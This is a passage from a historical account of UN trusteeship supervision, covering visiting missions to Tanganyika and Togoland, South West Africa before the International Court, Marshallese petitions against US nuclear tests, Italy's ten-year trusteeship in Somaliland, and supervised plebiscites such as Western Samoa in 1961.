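The 1954 mission to East Africa met a less willing government. John Reid of New Zealand chaired the mission, and the other members were Rafael Eguizábal of El Salvador, Rikhi Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. The majority thought Tanganyika could govern itself within a generation and proposed a timetable with the kind of target date the Assembly was also seeking. Reid dissented. According to a question in Hansard's *HC Deb 09 March 1955 vol 538 cc417-22* (1955), the mission also recommended introducing elections as an early step in constitutional reform.

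After five weeks in Tanganyika, the 1954 mission went beyond the Council's questionnaire and gave its own judgment about the pace. Britain objected strongly in a 58-page reply, which a library catalogue lists as the Government Printer's *Report of the United Nations visiting Mission to Tanganyika, 1954* (1954).

Britain also complained to Washington because Sears had supported the timetable. The episode tested the rule that members answered only to the Council. According to the *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Key)*, Sears had endorsed the proposal as an individual, and the British and Belgian governments "flatly rejected" it. The State Department then instructed him to tell the Council that the United States did not consider a timetable realistic or practical for Tanganyika or Ruanda-Urundi at that time. On 25 February 1955 he told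 members that his views differed somewhat from his government's.

Sears had therefore been free to write what he thought as a member of the mission, but had to speak against it as a delegate. This may have been the best that a council of governments could do. Independent experts could have defended their conclusions after the trip, whereas the mission's members went back to being diplomats. Sears told an official at the Department of the Interior that it was ridiculous to think other Council members would apply timetables to the Pacific Islands, America's own trust territory, which suggests that someone in Washington was worried they would.

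The Council heard people from Tanganyika before it decided. One was Sir Charles Phillips, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Trusteeship Council Fifteenth Session Official Records*. He chaired an organisation of the Legislative Council's unofficial members, whom the governor had appointed. Another was Julius Nyerere, the president of the Tanganyika African National Union, a nationalist party formed in July 1954. In March 1955 Nyerere supported the mission's main political proposals and asked for an assurance that Tanganyika's future government would be primarily African. Three of the four members of the Council's own mission had recommended a timetable, which made it harder for Britain to dismiss the new party's demand for one as unrepresentative.

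A majority on the mission was not enough to win the vote in the Council. France thought that Britain was guiding Tanganyika's development "at a satisfactory rate", according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Conditions in Tanganyika* (1955). In May the Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the House of Commons that the Council had not endorsed the mission's major political recommendations, in particular the timetable (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 May 1955 vol 540 c1667*, 1955).

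In a later letter, Sears defended an American vote that had asked Britain "merely to consider" a course of action touching on timetables, which he called "sacrosanct" to the Colonial Office. Nyerere returned for a later hearing, where he sat beside Marealle II, paramount chief of the Chagga. According to UN Trusteeship Council records, he said that for the first time he was not alone in putting the feelings of Tanganyika's people to the United Nations. Tanganyika became independent seven years after the visit, much sooner than the estimate Britain had fought.

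### Togoland, 1955

The Assembly's request for a special mission to the two Togolands raised the question of whether the Council could investigate a particular problem if the government did not want it to. New Zealand's invitation had kept this question from arising in 1947. El Salvador, India and Syria first proposed one mission with two separate jobs, the special study and the regular visit due that year. France objected that Article 87(c) allowed only periodic missions.

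France's reading was narrow but hard to get around. Article 87(d) allowed the Council to take other actions, but these had to conform to the trusteeship agreements, none of which provided for special investigations. Rule 97 provided for them but required France's consent. The Council could have voted for a special mission anyway, but the mission would have needed French cooperation to travel and work in French Togoland.

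The sponsors accepted France's compromise, which made the study part of the regular visit. Although the Council had formally lost a point of law, the study went ahead. Members from Australia, India, Syria and the United States visited in August and September and wrote a special report on unification in addition to the regular reports.

The timing also helped the Council. French Togoland was due for a visit in 1955, and the Assembly wanted an answer that year. If the same dispute had come up in 1956, France could have used its argument to delay any inquiry until the next regular visit, about two years later. The Council had avoided the problem in a similar way in 1952 by asking that year's regular West African mission to study the Ewe question. Visits every three years suited the supervision of schools, roads and local councils, but not a sudden crisis in a territory whose government did not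 want a visit.

### Agreed dates, official guides and publication

Governments always knew when a mission was coming. The first draft of the rules would have given them at least a month's notice and let them propose another date. One member wanted two months' notice and a chance for the government to comment on whether the visit was advisable. The Council rejected his amendments and adopted a rule with no notice requirement. In practice, the president asked the government which season suited it, and they agreed on a time. The digest records no difficulty over this up to 1954. Having to agree on dates therefore did not stop periodic visits, but it gave officials advance warning. They could presumably clean up a prison or brief a village chief before the mission arrived, though they could do little in a few weeks about a shortage of schools.

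Rule 96 also allowed representatives of the local administration to assist a mission, and they did so on its travels. In Samoa, two senior New Zealand officials flew in with the mission and stayed near it for most of the visit. A mission needed such help to find its way around, arrange meetings and get figures, but having officials nearby made it harder for inhabitants to speak freely. Under rule 89, the local authority received copies even of oral petitions, so a villager who complained formally could expect officials to read his complaint. Private conversations offered more protection, and the mission to Samoa used them to gather confidential evidence.

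The guides did not dictate the conclusions. The 1954 mission worked under the same rules, yet its majority made recommendations that Britain took 58 pages to answer. Lack of time was probably a greater constraint. In 16 days, four people could attend public meetings, visit some institutions and question officials, but could not follow up many individual complaints.

Governments had less control over the report. The original rule 99 left it unclear whether a report could be published before the Council had discussed it. Later in 1947 the Council changed the rule so that the mission itself could authorise publication. The Secretary-General sent the text to the administering authority and the other Council members, usually at the same time. The report became public two to four weeks later, after a delay chosen by the mission. Governments could use this time to prepare an answer, but they had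 no right to alter the text.

The Council then discussed the report together with the government's written observations and the next annual report. It usually adopted a resolution that took note of the mission's findings and invited the government to consider them carefully. The resolution also ordered the report and the observations to be printed together, whether or not the Council agreed with the findings.

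## Territories and zones beyond the Council's reach

The Council could use reports, petitions and visits to supervise a territory only if the governing state had accepted a trusteeship agreement. South Africa never accepted one for South West Africa, now Namibia. The United States accepted one for the Pacific Islands, but the agreement let it limit supervision in any area it closed for security reasons. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the territory until 1958.

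### South West Africa

South Africa, which had held the mandate for South West Africa since 1920, asked the General Assembly in 1946 to let it absorb the territory. The Assembly refused and recommended a trusteeship agreement, which South Africa declined to negotiate. South Africa sent the United Nations a report for 1946, which the Trusteeship Council examined, but in July 1949 the government announced that it would send no more. In its view, its duty to report had ended with the League of Nations.

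The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on South West Africa. Such an opinion does not bind governments as a judgment does. In July 1950 the judges held, by eight votes to six, that the Charter did not oblige South Africa to place the territory under trusteeship. But they also held that the mandate remained in force after the League dissolved. South Africa still had to submit annual reports and forward petitions, now to the United Nations, and could not change the territory's status on its own. The judges pointed out that if the mandate had lapsed, so had South Africa's authority to govern under it.

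The opinion also limited UN supervision of South West Africa to the degree that had applied under the League, and held that it should follow the League Council's procedure "as far as possible". South Africa did not comply. Even if it had, these limits would have left the inhabitants with weaker protection than people in Tanganyika had, and without regular visiting missions.

### A committee without a government to question

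In November 1953 the Assembly created a Committee on South West Africa to do roughly what the League's Permanent Mandates Commission had done. The committee was to examine reports, petitions and any other information it could find, and to write its own account of conditions in the territory. According to the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956), South Africa refused to forward the inhabitants' petitions, so the committee adopted a rule that let it accept them directly. It still had no South African comments on the petitions and no South African representative to question.

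Critics of the committee's work based arguments on the 1950 ceiling on supervision, and the Assembly went back to the Court twice. The 1955 dispute was about voting. The League Council had required unanimity, which let a mandatory power block criticism of itself, while the Assembly wanted to decide by a two-thirds majority. The Court unanimously upheld the two-thirds rule because the ceiling applied to the substance of supervision, not the voting method.

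In 1956 the Court considered whether the committee could hear petitioners in person, which the League's commission had never done. It held, by eight votes to five, that the Assembly could authorise hearings for people who had already petitioned in writing, provided the Assembly was satisfied that effective supervision required them. The majority reasoned that the League Council had created the right of petition itself, in 1923, and could have added hearings. The Assembly had inherited the League Council's powers, including unused ones. This was a generous reading, since the League Council had turned down hearings in 1927. It had, however, left itself free to adopt an exceptional procedure if the usual means failed to produce the necessary information.

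South Africa's refusal to cooperate helped persuade the majority of the International Court of Justice that the committee could hold hearings, a power the League's commission never had. Without a government reply to compare with a petition, the committee might accept the petitioner's statements untested. The Court thought hearings would reduce this risk and so serve South Africa's interests as well. It also treated the refusal as a practical reason to depart from the League's procedure.

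The committee could do little more than collect and publicise evidence. In December 1959 police and soldiers fired on residents of the Windhoek Location, an African township, who were resisting removal from their homes. They killed eleven people and injured at least 44. A resolution in the 1960 yearbook of the United Nations drew on the committee's report and on written and oral petitions from inhabitants. It also acknowledged a report that South Africa had sent on its own inquiry into the shootings, although South Africa denied that it owed the United Nations any reports.

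### From a failed lawsuit to an illegal occupation

The three opinions of the 1950s did not bind South Africa, so in 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued for a judgment that would. They relied on a clause of the mandate that sent disputes between the mandatory and other League members to an international court, and argued that apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, violated its duty to promote the inhabitants' welfare. The Court accepted jurisdiction in 1962 by eight votes to seven. In July 1966 it dismissed the claims without deciding whether apartheid breached the mandate. The judges had split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, broke the tie with his casting vote. The majority held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants.

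The inhabitants could not sue, other states could not sue on their behalf, and the United Nations could obtain only advisory opinions. The Assembly responded in October 1966 by declaring the mandate at an end and taking responsibility for the territory. South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the Court what the legal consequences were.

In its June 1971 opinion, the Court held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa was in the territory illegally and had to withdraw, and by eleven to four that UN members must recognise the illegality and avoid dealings that implied otherwise. The opinion went much further than anything the Trusteeship Council could do to an administering authority, because it challenged South Africa's right to govern and not just particular policies. But South Africa rejected it, and Namibia became independent only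 in 1990.

### The strategic area

The Pacific Islands were the only strategic area, so Article 83 of the Charter gave all UN functions there to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The four goals of trusteeship still applied to the area's people. The Security Council was to use the Trusteeship Council's help in political, economic, social and educational matters, subject to the trusteeship agreement and security considerations.

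The Security Council approved the agreement in resolution 21. Several of its clauses, in the UN Security Council's *21 (1947). Resolution of 2 April 1947* (1947), later bore on the nuclear tests:

- Article 1 designated the whole territory a strategic area, although the Charter allowed an agreement to designate only part of one.
- Article 5 entitled the United States to build bases and station forces there.
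- Article 6 required it to protect the inhabitants' health and to protect them against losing their lands and resources.
- Article 13 applied the Charter's rules on reports, petitions and visits, but let the United States decide how far they applied in areas it had closed for security reasons.
- Article 15 ruled out any change to the agreement, or any end to it, without American consent.

One member of the Security Council wanted the Council to be able to amend or end the agreement on its own, but the others voted this down. The American delegate said he would not vote against two other amendments that his government disliked, because a veto would be improper when the United States was a party to the agreement. According to the United Nations' *Article 83*, he added that the United States could withdraw the draft instead. This threat was considerable because the United States already occupied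 the islands and the Security Council had no way to make it accept trusteeship on other terms.

The Security Council took almost two more years to decide which council would do the routine work. Two members wanted the Security Council to keep it and ask the Trusteeship Council for help only with specific tasks, but the majority preferred a standing arrangement. Resolution 70, adopted on 7 March 1949 by eight votes to none with three abstentions, asked the Trusteeship Council to handle reports, petitions and visits on the Security Council's behalf. The Security Council would see the questionnaire a month before the United States did and would be told of each report and petition on arrival. This gave it time to stop the Trusteeship Council from dealing with security matters.

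In practice the Security Council did not involve itself in supervision. It did not comment on the questionnaire, and up to 1954 it received the Trusteeship Council's reports without discussing them. The United States also used Article 13 sparingly. It barred visiting missions from two atolls, Eniwetok and Bikini, whose inhabitants it had moved to make room for nuclear tests. It notified the Security Council, which never considered either closure. The rest of the territory received missions in 1950 and 1953, and its inhabitants could petition like anyone else.

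### The petition of 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, inside an area that Article 13 let it close to inspectors. The test, called Castle Bravo, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and radioactive dust from it fell on Rongelap and Utirik, two inhabited atolls outside the closed area.

Seven weeks later, eleven members of a standing committee of the Marshallese Congress and a hundred other islanders signed a petition to the United Nations. They offered to supply more signatures, but collecting them by ship would take about three months. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) contains the text, which describes burns, nausea, hair loss and falling blood counts among the people of the two atolls. The petitioners also wrote about land, which they called "the very life of the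 people". Bikini and Eniwetok had been taken for the tests and Kwajalein for the military, and people now wondered which atoll would be next.

They made two requests:

1. The United States should stop all such tests in the area immediately.
2. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of everyone in the world, and no other site was available, the United States should take every precaution and first move people and their valuables to a safe distance. It should also teach islanders about safety, train Marshallese medical workers and set aside money for lost property. The people of Rongelap had drunk contaminated water because nobody had told them not to.

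The petitioners said they were not rejecting American rule, which they called the most agreeable in their memory. One of the signatories, the schools superintendent Dwight Heine, spoke for them in New York that July. An American official who reported on the meetings praised him as an effective spokesman for the Micronesians, the administering authority and the "free world", according to a note to Gerig in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*.

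Nuclear testing was a security matter, but the Security Council did not take the petition away from the Trusteeship Council. In the Standing Committee on Petitions, a Soviet draft to stop the tests failed by one vote to three. India's draft, which would have sought the Court's opinion on whether the tests were legal, failed by two to three. A milder text from Belgium, France and Britain tied three to three, with India, Syria and the Soviet Union opposed. That text then passed in the full Council by nine votes to three. El Salvador, Haiti and China joined the six administering states in favour, so it would have passed easily without the United States' vote.

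On 15 July the Council adopted a resolution recommending that the United States take precautions to ensure that no inhabitants "are again endangered" if it considered further tests necessary for world peace and security. The petitioners had not said who should judge whether tests were necessary, and the Council left this to the United States, which was carrying them out. The Council also omitted the petitioners' condition that no other site be available. Mason Sears, the American delegate, told his government that the Council had "tacitly" approved continued testing.

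The United States accepted the recommendation on precautions, a British minister told Parliament in November 1954 (Hansard, 1954). The territory's American high commissioner, Midkiff, guaranteed the islanders fair compensation "for losses of all sorts" (*Statement by Midkiff, High Commissioner*). In the Press' *H-Bomb Tests in Pacific* (1954), unnamed Council sources said that the United States had met all its trusteeship obligations by giving notice of the tests in April 1953, when the Soviet Union had not objected. This was a weaker defence, because advance notice could hardly satisfy the separate duty to protect the inhabitants' health.

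American officials worried about keeping these promises. On 23 July, Sears wrote to the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could not risk another accident, and that even its closest allies might stop supporting the tests. He also urged prompt payment to the people of Rongelap, Utirik and Bikini, since he expected the Trusteeship Council to ask about it the following year. The acting secretary of state passed this warning to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the tests, and asked what the commission was doing about it (Smith, 1954). In a December letter, the commission said it was interested in an "expeditious settlement" (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

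### The petition of 1956

The next visiting mission reached Majuro, in the Marshall Islands, in March 1956, just after the Marshallese had learned that another series of tests was coming. At a meeting on 8 March, the same Congress committee told the mission that it stood by its 1954 petition. The mission's members were unsure whether the committee meant this statement to go to the Trusteeship Council at once or only into their report, so they called a representative back to ask. The committee wanted immediate action and put its request in writing. The mission's chairman, John McPherson of Britain, sent it to New York on 11 March.

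*Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956) circulated the new petition and the draft American reply within the Atomic Energy Commission. The islanders wrote that the United States had ignored their first request but had met the second "to some degree". The Rongelap people had good housing and excellent medical care, but two years after the test they were still living on a small island far from home. The owners of Bikini and Eniwetok had received neither their land nor any compensation.

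The American draft reply was far more detailed than most governments' answers to petitions. It said that President Eisenhower himself had decided to continue testing because of the Soviet threat, after a search found no other site as suitable. The coming tests would generally be smaller than those of 1954. The danger area contained no inhabited part of the trust territory, ships and aircraft would patrol it, and monitoring teams would work on sixteen islands. There were plans to evacuate people if necessary. The draft admitted that the Marshallese had cause for dissatisfaction over their land claims, but reported progress within the government on terms for compensation. It expressed hope that the Rongelap people could go home in the early autumn.

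India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, led the opposition in the Council. He wanted the Soviet Union to stop its tests too, but he objected particularly to tests in a trust territory, because it belonged to no country and was the United Nations' responsibility. He also disliked the reference to Eisenhower, because he felt free to criticise a government but not a head of state. The Council approved the committee's recommendations on 29 March by nine votes to four, with India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria against. It called for precautions, urgent settlement of the Bikini and Eniwetok land claims, and compensation if the new tests caused losses.

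The Marshallese petitioners had their answer within three weeks, before the new tests began, whereas the Meru had waited almost a year and lost their homes in the meantime. They therefore got about the best treatment the petition procedure could offer, but it did not stop the tests. In the debate on the American report for 1956–57, the Soviet delegate again protested against tests then in progress, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of Conditions in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands*. *Replies to Questions from the Office of the Legislative Counsel* states that American testing in the Pacific continued until a voluntary moratorium in late 1958.

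### Open refusal and exemption

South Africa's refusal deprived the United Nations of official information and access. The United States, by contrast, supplied reports, admitted missions to most of the territory, sent its high commissioner to New York and answered the petitioners point by point. The Trusteeship Council's members therefore knew much more about Rongelap than the Committee on South West Africa could know about Windhoek, but this knowledge gave them no more control over the question that mattered most to the Marshallese.

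By cooperating, the United States also gained majority approval, which South Africa never obtained. After the 1956 vote, a news agency reported that the United Nations had given the tests "its blessing". The resolution's safeguards were real concessions to the petitioners, but it also let Washington present the tests as accepted by the supervising body. Over two decades, South Africa's defiance led to the loss of its legal right to govern, while the American tests never put the trusteeship itself in doubt.

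Article 13 did not by itself make the tests lawful. It limited what the United Nations could inspect, but did not cancel the duties to protect health and land. The provision allowing the United States to build bases and station forces offered some support for testing, though it did not mention weapons tests. The International Court never ruled on the question, although India threatened to take it to the Assembly in 1954. Heine and the American chemist Linus Pauling later argued in an American court that the tests violated the trusteeship agreement. The trial court rejected their argument, and in 1960 an appeal court held that they had no standing to sue. Ethiopia and Liberia met much the same obstacle in 1966.

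The American government was less sure of its legal position than it sounded in public. In October 1961, when it was considering new atmospheric tests, Secretary of State Rusk advised the Atomic Energy Commission against returning to Eniwetok. In *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg, October 29*, he had no doubt that testing there was legitimate but admitted there was a "plausible argument" to the contrary. The United States had deliberately avoided a detailed legal defence for fear of drawing attention to it. Rusk worried that the International Court might order a halt, that the United States would have to defend itself in both councils, and that the islanders would remember the tests when they eventually voted on their future.

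All of these concerns came from the territory's trust status, so the letter is good evidence that supervision made testing there more difficult, even though it had not prevented any of the tests up to 1958. When the United States resumed atmospheric testing in the Pacific in 1962, it used Johnston Atoll, an American possession, and Christmas Island, part of a British colony, instead of the Marshall Islands. Neither site came under the Trusteeship Council.

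## A fixed deadline and a resident advisory council in Somaliland

Somaliland was the only trust territory with either a fixed date for independence or a resident advisory council. The terms of Italy's trusteeship set the date ten years ahead, whereas most administering authorities could put off independence for as long as they judged the inhabitants unready. Italy also had to consult a United Nations Advisory Council, based in the capital, Mogadishu, and made up of representatives of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines.

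### A trusteeship that ended by itself

Italy gave up its African colonies in the peace treaty of 1947, and the General Assembly decided the future of Libya and Somaliland on 21 November 1949. Resolution 289 A (IV), in the UN General Assembly's *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies*, recommended that Libya become independent by 1 January 1952 and Somaliland after ten years under Italian trusteeship. India had wanted stricter terms, including independence within five years, a constitution that the United Nations could amend, and judges whom Italy could not remove without UN consent. The Assembly kept the ten-year term but asked the negotiators to use India's text as a guide. The deadline and the Advisory Council probably made it easier for doubtful governments to vote for Italy's return, which the Somali Youth League, the territory's most militant nationalist party, opposed.

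A committee of six Trusteeship Council members then negotiated the terms with Italy. No Somali party asked to appear before it. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Negotiation and Adoption of a Draft Trusteeship Agreement for Italian Somaliland* (1950) contains the committee's draft of 19 January 1950, under which the agreement would lapse ten years after the Assembly approved it. Somaliland would then become an independent sovereign state without anyone having to certify that it was ready. Italy had to submit a plan for handing over the government at least 18 months before the agreement lapsed. An annex placed sovereignty in the people of the territory, with Italy exercising it on their behalf. Unlike the earlier agreements, the draft also committed Italy to facilitate special investigations, though Italy had to agree to the timing and arrangements.

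The Trusteeship Council adopted the *Trusteeship Agreement for the Territory of Somaliland under Italian Administration* on 27 January 1950. Italy took over from the British military administration in April. The Assembly approved the agreement on 2 December 1950, which set the deadline at 2 December 1960.

### What the Advisory Council could see, ask and report

Under the draft, Italy had to keep the Advisory Council fully informed about the territory's political, economic, social and educational progress, including new laws, and give it free access to the sources of information it needed. The members could offer advice whenever they liked. On some matters Italy had to ask for it:

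- plans for self-government, the economy, education, labour and the final transfer of power;
- emergency ordinances and defence installations;
- transfers of more than a thousand acres of farmland to outsiders.

Italy did not have to follow the advice. If it refused, the advisory council's members could take the matter to the Trusteeship Council in New York, where they could speak but not vote. They could report jointly, by majority or separately.

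The Advisory Council could follow a measure from proposal to enforcement, whereas visiting missions came for a few weeks. Missions signed a joint report, but an Advisory Council member who disagreed with the other two could say so in public. None of the three governments represented on the Advisory Council administered a trust territory. The Secretary-General sent these governments copies of petitions about Somaliland, such as one from the Somali Youth League (1951). Some petitioners wrote directly to the Advisory Council, which forwarded their letters to New York, including one from Lawaha (1952).

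These advantages depended on the members being in the territory. In June 1952 El Salvador's delegate complained that the absence of one or two members had delayed the work. A year later the Philippine member, Pastrana, reported that he had just spent eight months in Somaliland without a break.

### Three members, three views of the job

The Colombian member, de Holte Castello, thought the Advisory Council should work through the Italian administration and go to New York only if Italy rejected its advice. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of the annual report of the Administering Authority* (1951), he listed some results of this approach. The Italian Administrator had agreed to consult the Advisory Council on the budget. He had also accepted its view that political parties should have more seats on advisory bodies than their following justified, to help the country move away from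 a tribal system.

The Philippine member was much more critical in an annex to the Advisory Council's report for 1951–52, which the Soviet delegate quoted at length in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of the annual report on the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1952). According to the annex, police arrested two or three thousand people in one night after an attempt on one man's life, most of them members of the Somali Youth League. It stated that the police beat many of those arrested and sent between 150 and 200 away from Mogadishu without trial. Belgium's delegate, Ryckmans, called it "most regrettable" that disagreements within the Advisory Council had become public, and warned its members not to identify themselves with political parties. France argued that the members could deal with the Italian administration only as a body. If they had also acted only as a body in New York,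 the Trusteeship Council might have heard only what all three could agree on.

By June 1953 the Philippines had changed its tone, and Pastrana vouched for Italy's good faith. Egypt's member, Hammad, now made the most detailed complaints, recorded in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of the annual report on the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1953). Italy had asked for advice eighteen times in 1951–52 but only eleven times the following year, often on minor matters. It sought advice on a four-month exemption from export duty for raw cotton, but only informed the Advisory Council of a permanent cut in other duties. The Advisory Council learned of oil concessions several months after they had taken effect. It had not yet received that year's budget, despite the Administrator's promise in 1951.

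Egypt was paying for five professors of Islamic law in Mogadishu and giving scholarships to dozens of Somali students, so it was competing with Italy for influence and was not a neutral observer. But Hammad cited particular measures, which Italy's special representative could have disputed, and he praised the administration on other points. His account suggests that a right to information was of little use when the government decided what counted as important and when to send it.

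### Nine people held without trial

The members also disagreed about petitions. De Holte Castello wanted to settle complaints informally with the Italians before the complaints reached New York. Hammad wanted a formal role, since the members could meet most petitioners in person. France and El Salvador insisted that only the Trusteeship Council could examine petitions, though El Salvador allowed rare exceptions.

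On 26 November 1951 the Advisory Council received a petition from a tribal chief, Malim Aden Merehan, complaining that nine people had been in prison for more than a year without trial. After the petition reached New York, Italy's special representative, Spinelli, confirmed the facts during its examination. The Soviet delegate raised the case again in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of the annual report on Somaliland under Italian administration for 1951* (1952) and compared it with Italy's annual report, which stated that nobody could lose their liberty without a judge's warrant.

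Spinelli blamed the delay on the difficulty of finding witnesses in Somaliland. But he added that this was one of the cases that had convinced Italy to pass a law in April 1952 limiting detention before trial to two, three or five months. According to Ryckmans, an accused person would now go free after five months at most, even if the investigation was unfinished.

The petition was probably not the only cause, since Italy had reason to appear responsive and the 1951 visiting mission had also criticised long detentions. Still, few petitioners in the trusteeship system saw the law change within five months.

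### The campaign for dates elsewhere

Once Somaliland, one of the poorest trust territories, had a date for independence, it was harder to explain why the others could not have one. In January 1952 the General Assembly adopted resolution 558 (VI), which invited the other administering authorities to estimate in their annual reports how long each territory would need to reach self-government or independence. It asked for separate report sections on progress towards self-government in resolutions 752 (VIII), 858 (IX) and 946 (X), adopted from 1953 to 1955. The Assembly left Somaliland out because its date was already settled.

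The Trusteeship Council complied but did not produce a timetable. According to the United Nations digest, the Council's 1956 report to the Assembly had such sections for eight territories, and a third part that was essentially an index to them. The Assembly could do little more than ask again, because it could not write a date into an agreement without the administering state's consent. In December 1959 it was still inviting Britain and Belgium, in resolution 1413 (XIV), to propose timetables for Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi.

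Supporters of a fixed deadline thought it would force a government to prepare. In 1953, for example, Pastrana reminded the Trusteeship Council that independence was seven years and five months away, and worked backwards from that date. He said Somalis should head all 27 districts by 1955, and an elected convention should start on a constitution two years before independence. Members could measure Italy's progress against such a plan. Their recommendation for a legislature in New Guinea had no date, so they could never say Australia was late. A deadline also meant that the government that would lose power no longer had the final say on whether the territory was ready.

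The Charter set no date for independence, which supported the administering states' case against a fixed deadline. They also objected that independence might arrive before there were institutions to support it. France's delegate said in 1952 that, at best, Somaliland's ten-year deadline had been chosen "on a theoretical basis". He feared that haste would lead to mistakes and so defeat its own purpose. Britain and the United States raised similar objections to the timetable that a visiting mission proposed for Tanganyika in 1954.

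Ryckmans also warned in the same debate that a government working to a deadline might build schools and clinics that the new state could not afford to run. Italy had reported in 1951 that the deadline made investors reluctant to put money into projects that could not repay them within ten years. It asked for an international guarantee that would outlast the trusteeship. New Zealand's delegate recalled the same difficulty in mandates that were due for early independence.

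A deadline could also discourage frank discussion. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's summary of a 1955 debate, one delegation argued that any doubt about the 1960 deadline would embarrass Italy and affect the Somali people. An honest warning that preparations were behind schedule could easily have looked like an attack on independence.

### How ready Somaliland was

The number of pupils in Somaliland rose from about 2,850 in 1950 to 16,250 in 1953. De Holte Castello pointed out that the country still had no university graduates. Hammad reported that only 30 to 60 per cent of registered pupils attended, and that village children were learning about the Trojan War. Even under the five-year plan that Italy drew up with UNESCO, there would be only 440 secondary pupils by 1955–56.

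Children also had to learn in Italian or Arabic because Somali had no agreed script. The Advisory Council recommended developing one, and Ryckmans suggested in 1952 that a simple version of the Latin alphabet would do. The deadline evidently helped to fill classrooms, but Somalis remained divided over the script, and Somalia adopted a Latin one only in 1972.

In 1953 Somalis held more than 6,000 of about 7,000 government posts, but few of the senior ones. They headed two of the 27 districts and made up 16 of the 100 officers in the Security Corps. Italy had opened a school of political administration in 1951 to train replacements for its own officials, and half of the first students belonged to the Somali Youth League. Abdullahi Issa, who represented the League in New York in 1953, became head of a Somali government in 1956, although the Italian Administrator kept a veto. Somali ministers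 therefore had four years in office before independence. Those years are the best evidence for the deadline's supporters, because Italy had to hand over real responsibilities while it was still there to help.

*The process of drafting the 1960 Somali Constitution* (Trunji, 2018) says the trusteeship agreement did not make clear whether Italy should prepare a constitution or leave it to the independent government. Italy decided to start before independence, but the work ran late. In November 1959, the UN Advisory Council for Somaliland listed the remaining arrangements for the transfer of power under fifteen headings in its *Memorandum submitted by the United Nations Advisory Council*. The first was a law to let the Legislative Assembly act as a constituent assembly. Pastrana had wanted a convention to start work a year earlier.

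By then the Legislative Assembly had passed a motion for early independence, as the Advisory Council's principal secretary, Cebe-Habersky (1959), reported in *Extract from a Report dated 7 September 1959*. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months ahead of the deadline, and united with British Somaliland the same day. The constituent assembly had approved the constitution less than two weeks earlier, and voters did not vote on it until 1961. The frontier with Ethiopia, which the agreement had left for later negotiation, was still in dispute, and the deadline did not bind Ethiopia to settle it.

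The objectors' warnings proved most accurate on finance. In 1953 Italy was paying more than two-thirds of the territory's budget, and De Holte Castello calculated that without this money two-thirds of what the trusteeship had achieved would disappear. Exports also depended on Italy, whose state monopoly bought nearly all of the banana crop and resold it to Italians at two or three times the world price. After 1960 Somalia still needed foreign grants to balance its budget.

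It is less clear that a later date would have helped. Only about a tenth of the land was suitable for farming, and much of the population moved with its herds in search of water. Wartime destruction had closed the salt works, once a major source of revenue, and Italy had trouble finding the capital to rebuild them. A longer trusteeship would have postponed the loss of the Italian subsidy but would not by itself have given the country another source of income.

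## Votes on the future of a territory under UN supervision

Somaliland's trusteeship agreement settled in advance that it would become independent, but in most other territories the outcome was open. Article 76 of the Charter made the outcome depend partly on the inhabitants' wishes but did not mention voting. Between 1956 and 1961, the General Assembly had several territories vote under UN supervision before it let their trusteeships end.

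The General Assembly did not always insist on a special vote. The United Nations plebiscite report (1961) summarises the pattern that a 1959 visiting mission to Western Samoa found in earlier cases. If a legislature elected by universal suffrage asked for independence, the Assembly accepted the request without consulting the people again. It wanted a plebiscite or something similar when only part of the adult population had elected the legislature, or when the territory was to join another state.

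In a UN-supervised plebiscite, the inhabitants voted directly on their future. The Assembly approved the questions, the administering authority ran the poll, and a UN plebiscite commissioner supervised it on the Assembly's behalf. UN observation was weaker: UN representatives watched a vote that others had designed, as Council missions later did in Palau. France held a referendum in French Togoland in 1956 without UN supervision or observation, and the Assembly refused to end the trusteeship on the basis of the result. Even after a supervised vote, a trusteeship ended only if the Assembly and the administering authority agreed to end it.

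### What a plebiscite commissioner could do

The 1961 plebiscite in Western Samoa illustrates the division of labour. New Zealand appointed two administrators, one a New Zealander and the other a Samoan. Their staff registered voters, printed the ballot papers, ran the polling places and counted the votes. The UN commissioner, Najmuddine Rifai, had to consult New Zealand on these arrangements and supervise how officials carried them out. He could ask for changes but could not order them, and he had mixed success:

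- The ballot paper told people that they "must" vote on both questions, so officials might have rejected a paper with only one answer. Rifai queried this, and New Zealand changed the word to "should".
- He wanted as many eligible Samoans living in New Zealand as possible to vote. The two governments agreed only to let people vote there if they had registered before leaving Samoa, which covered 47 people.
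- He was worried that someone might read the serial number on a ballot paper and trace the voter. At his request, polling staff folded down the numbered corner and fastened it.

Rifai also tried to stay out of organising the vote. Officials suggested that UN observers urge people to appoint scrutineers, who would watch the polling places for irregularities. He declined, but let the observers ask people whether they had appointed any and explain why scrutineers were important.

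On polling day, nine observers covered almost 150 polling places between them, but could not reach four on two small islands. They followed the count closely, and one asked for a recount of the ballots from 26 polling places. The administrators threw out 72 ballots after investigating apparent double voting. A commissioner could test the count fairly thoroughly with a small staff, but the Assembly and the administering authority had largely settled the question on the ballot and who could vote before he arrived.

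### The argument for trusting the result

The case for treating a supervised vote as an act of self-determination depends on four premises:

1. **A fair unit.** The people whose votes officials add together are the people who ought to decide together.
2. **A full set of options.** The ballot includes every realistic future that a substantial part of the population wants.
3. **Free campaigning.** Supporters of each option can organise and speak without fear, and voters can find out what the options mean.
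4. **An honest count.** Officials register everyone entitled to vote, protect the secrecy of the ballot and report the result accurately.

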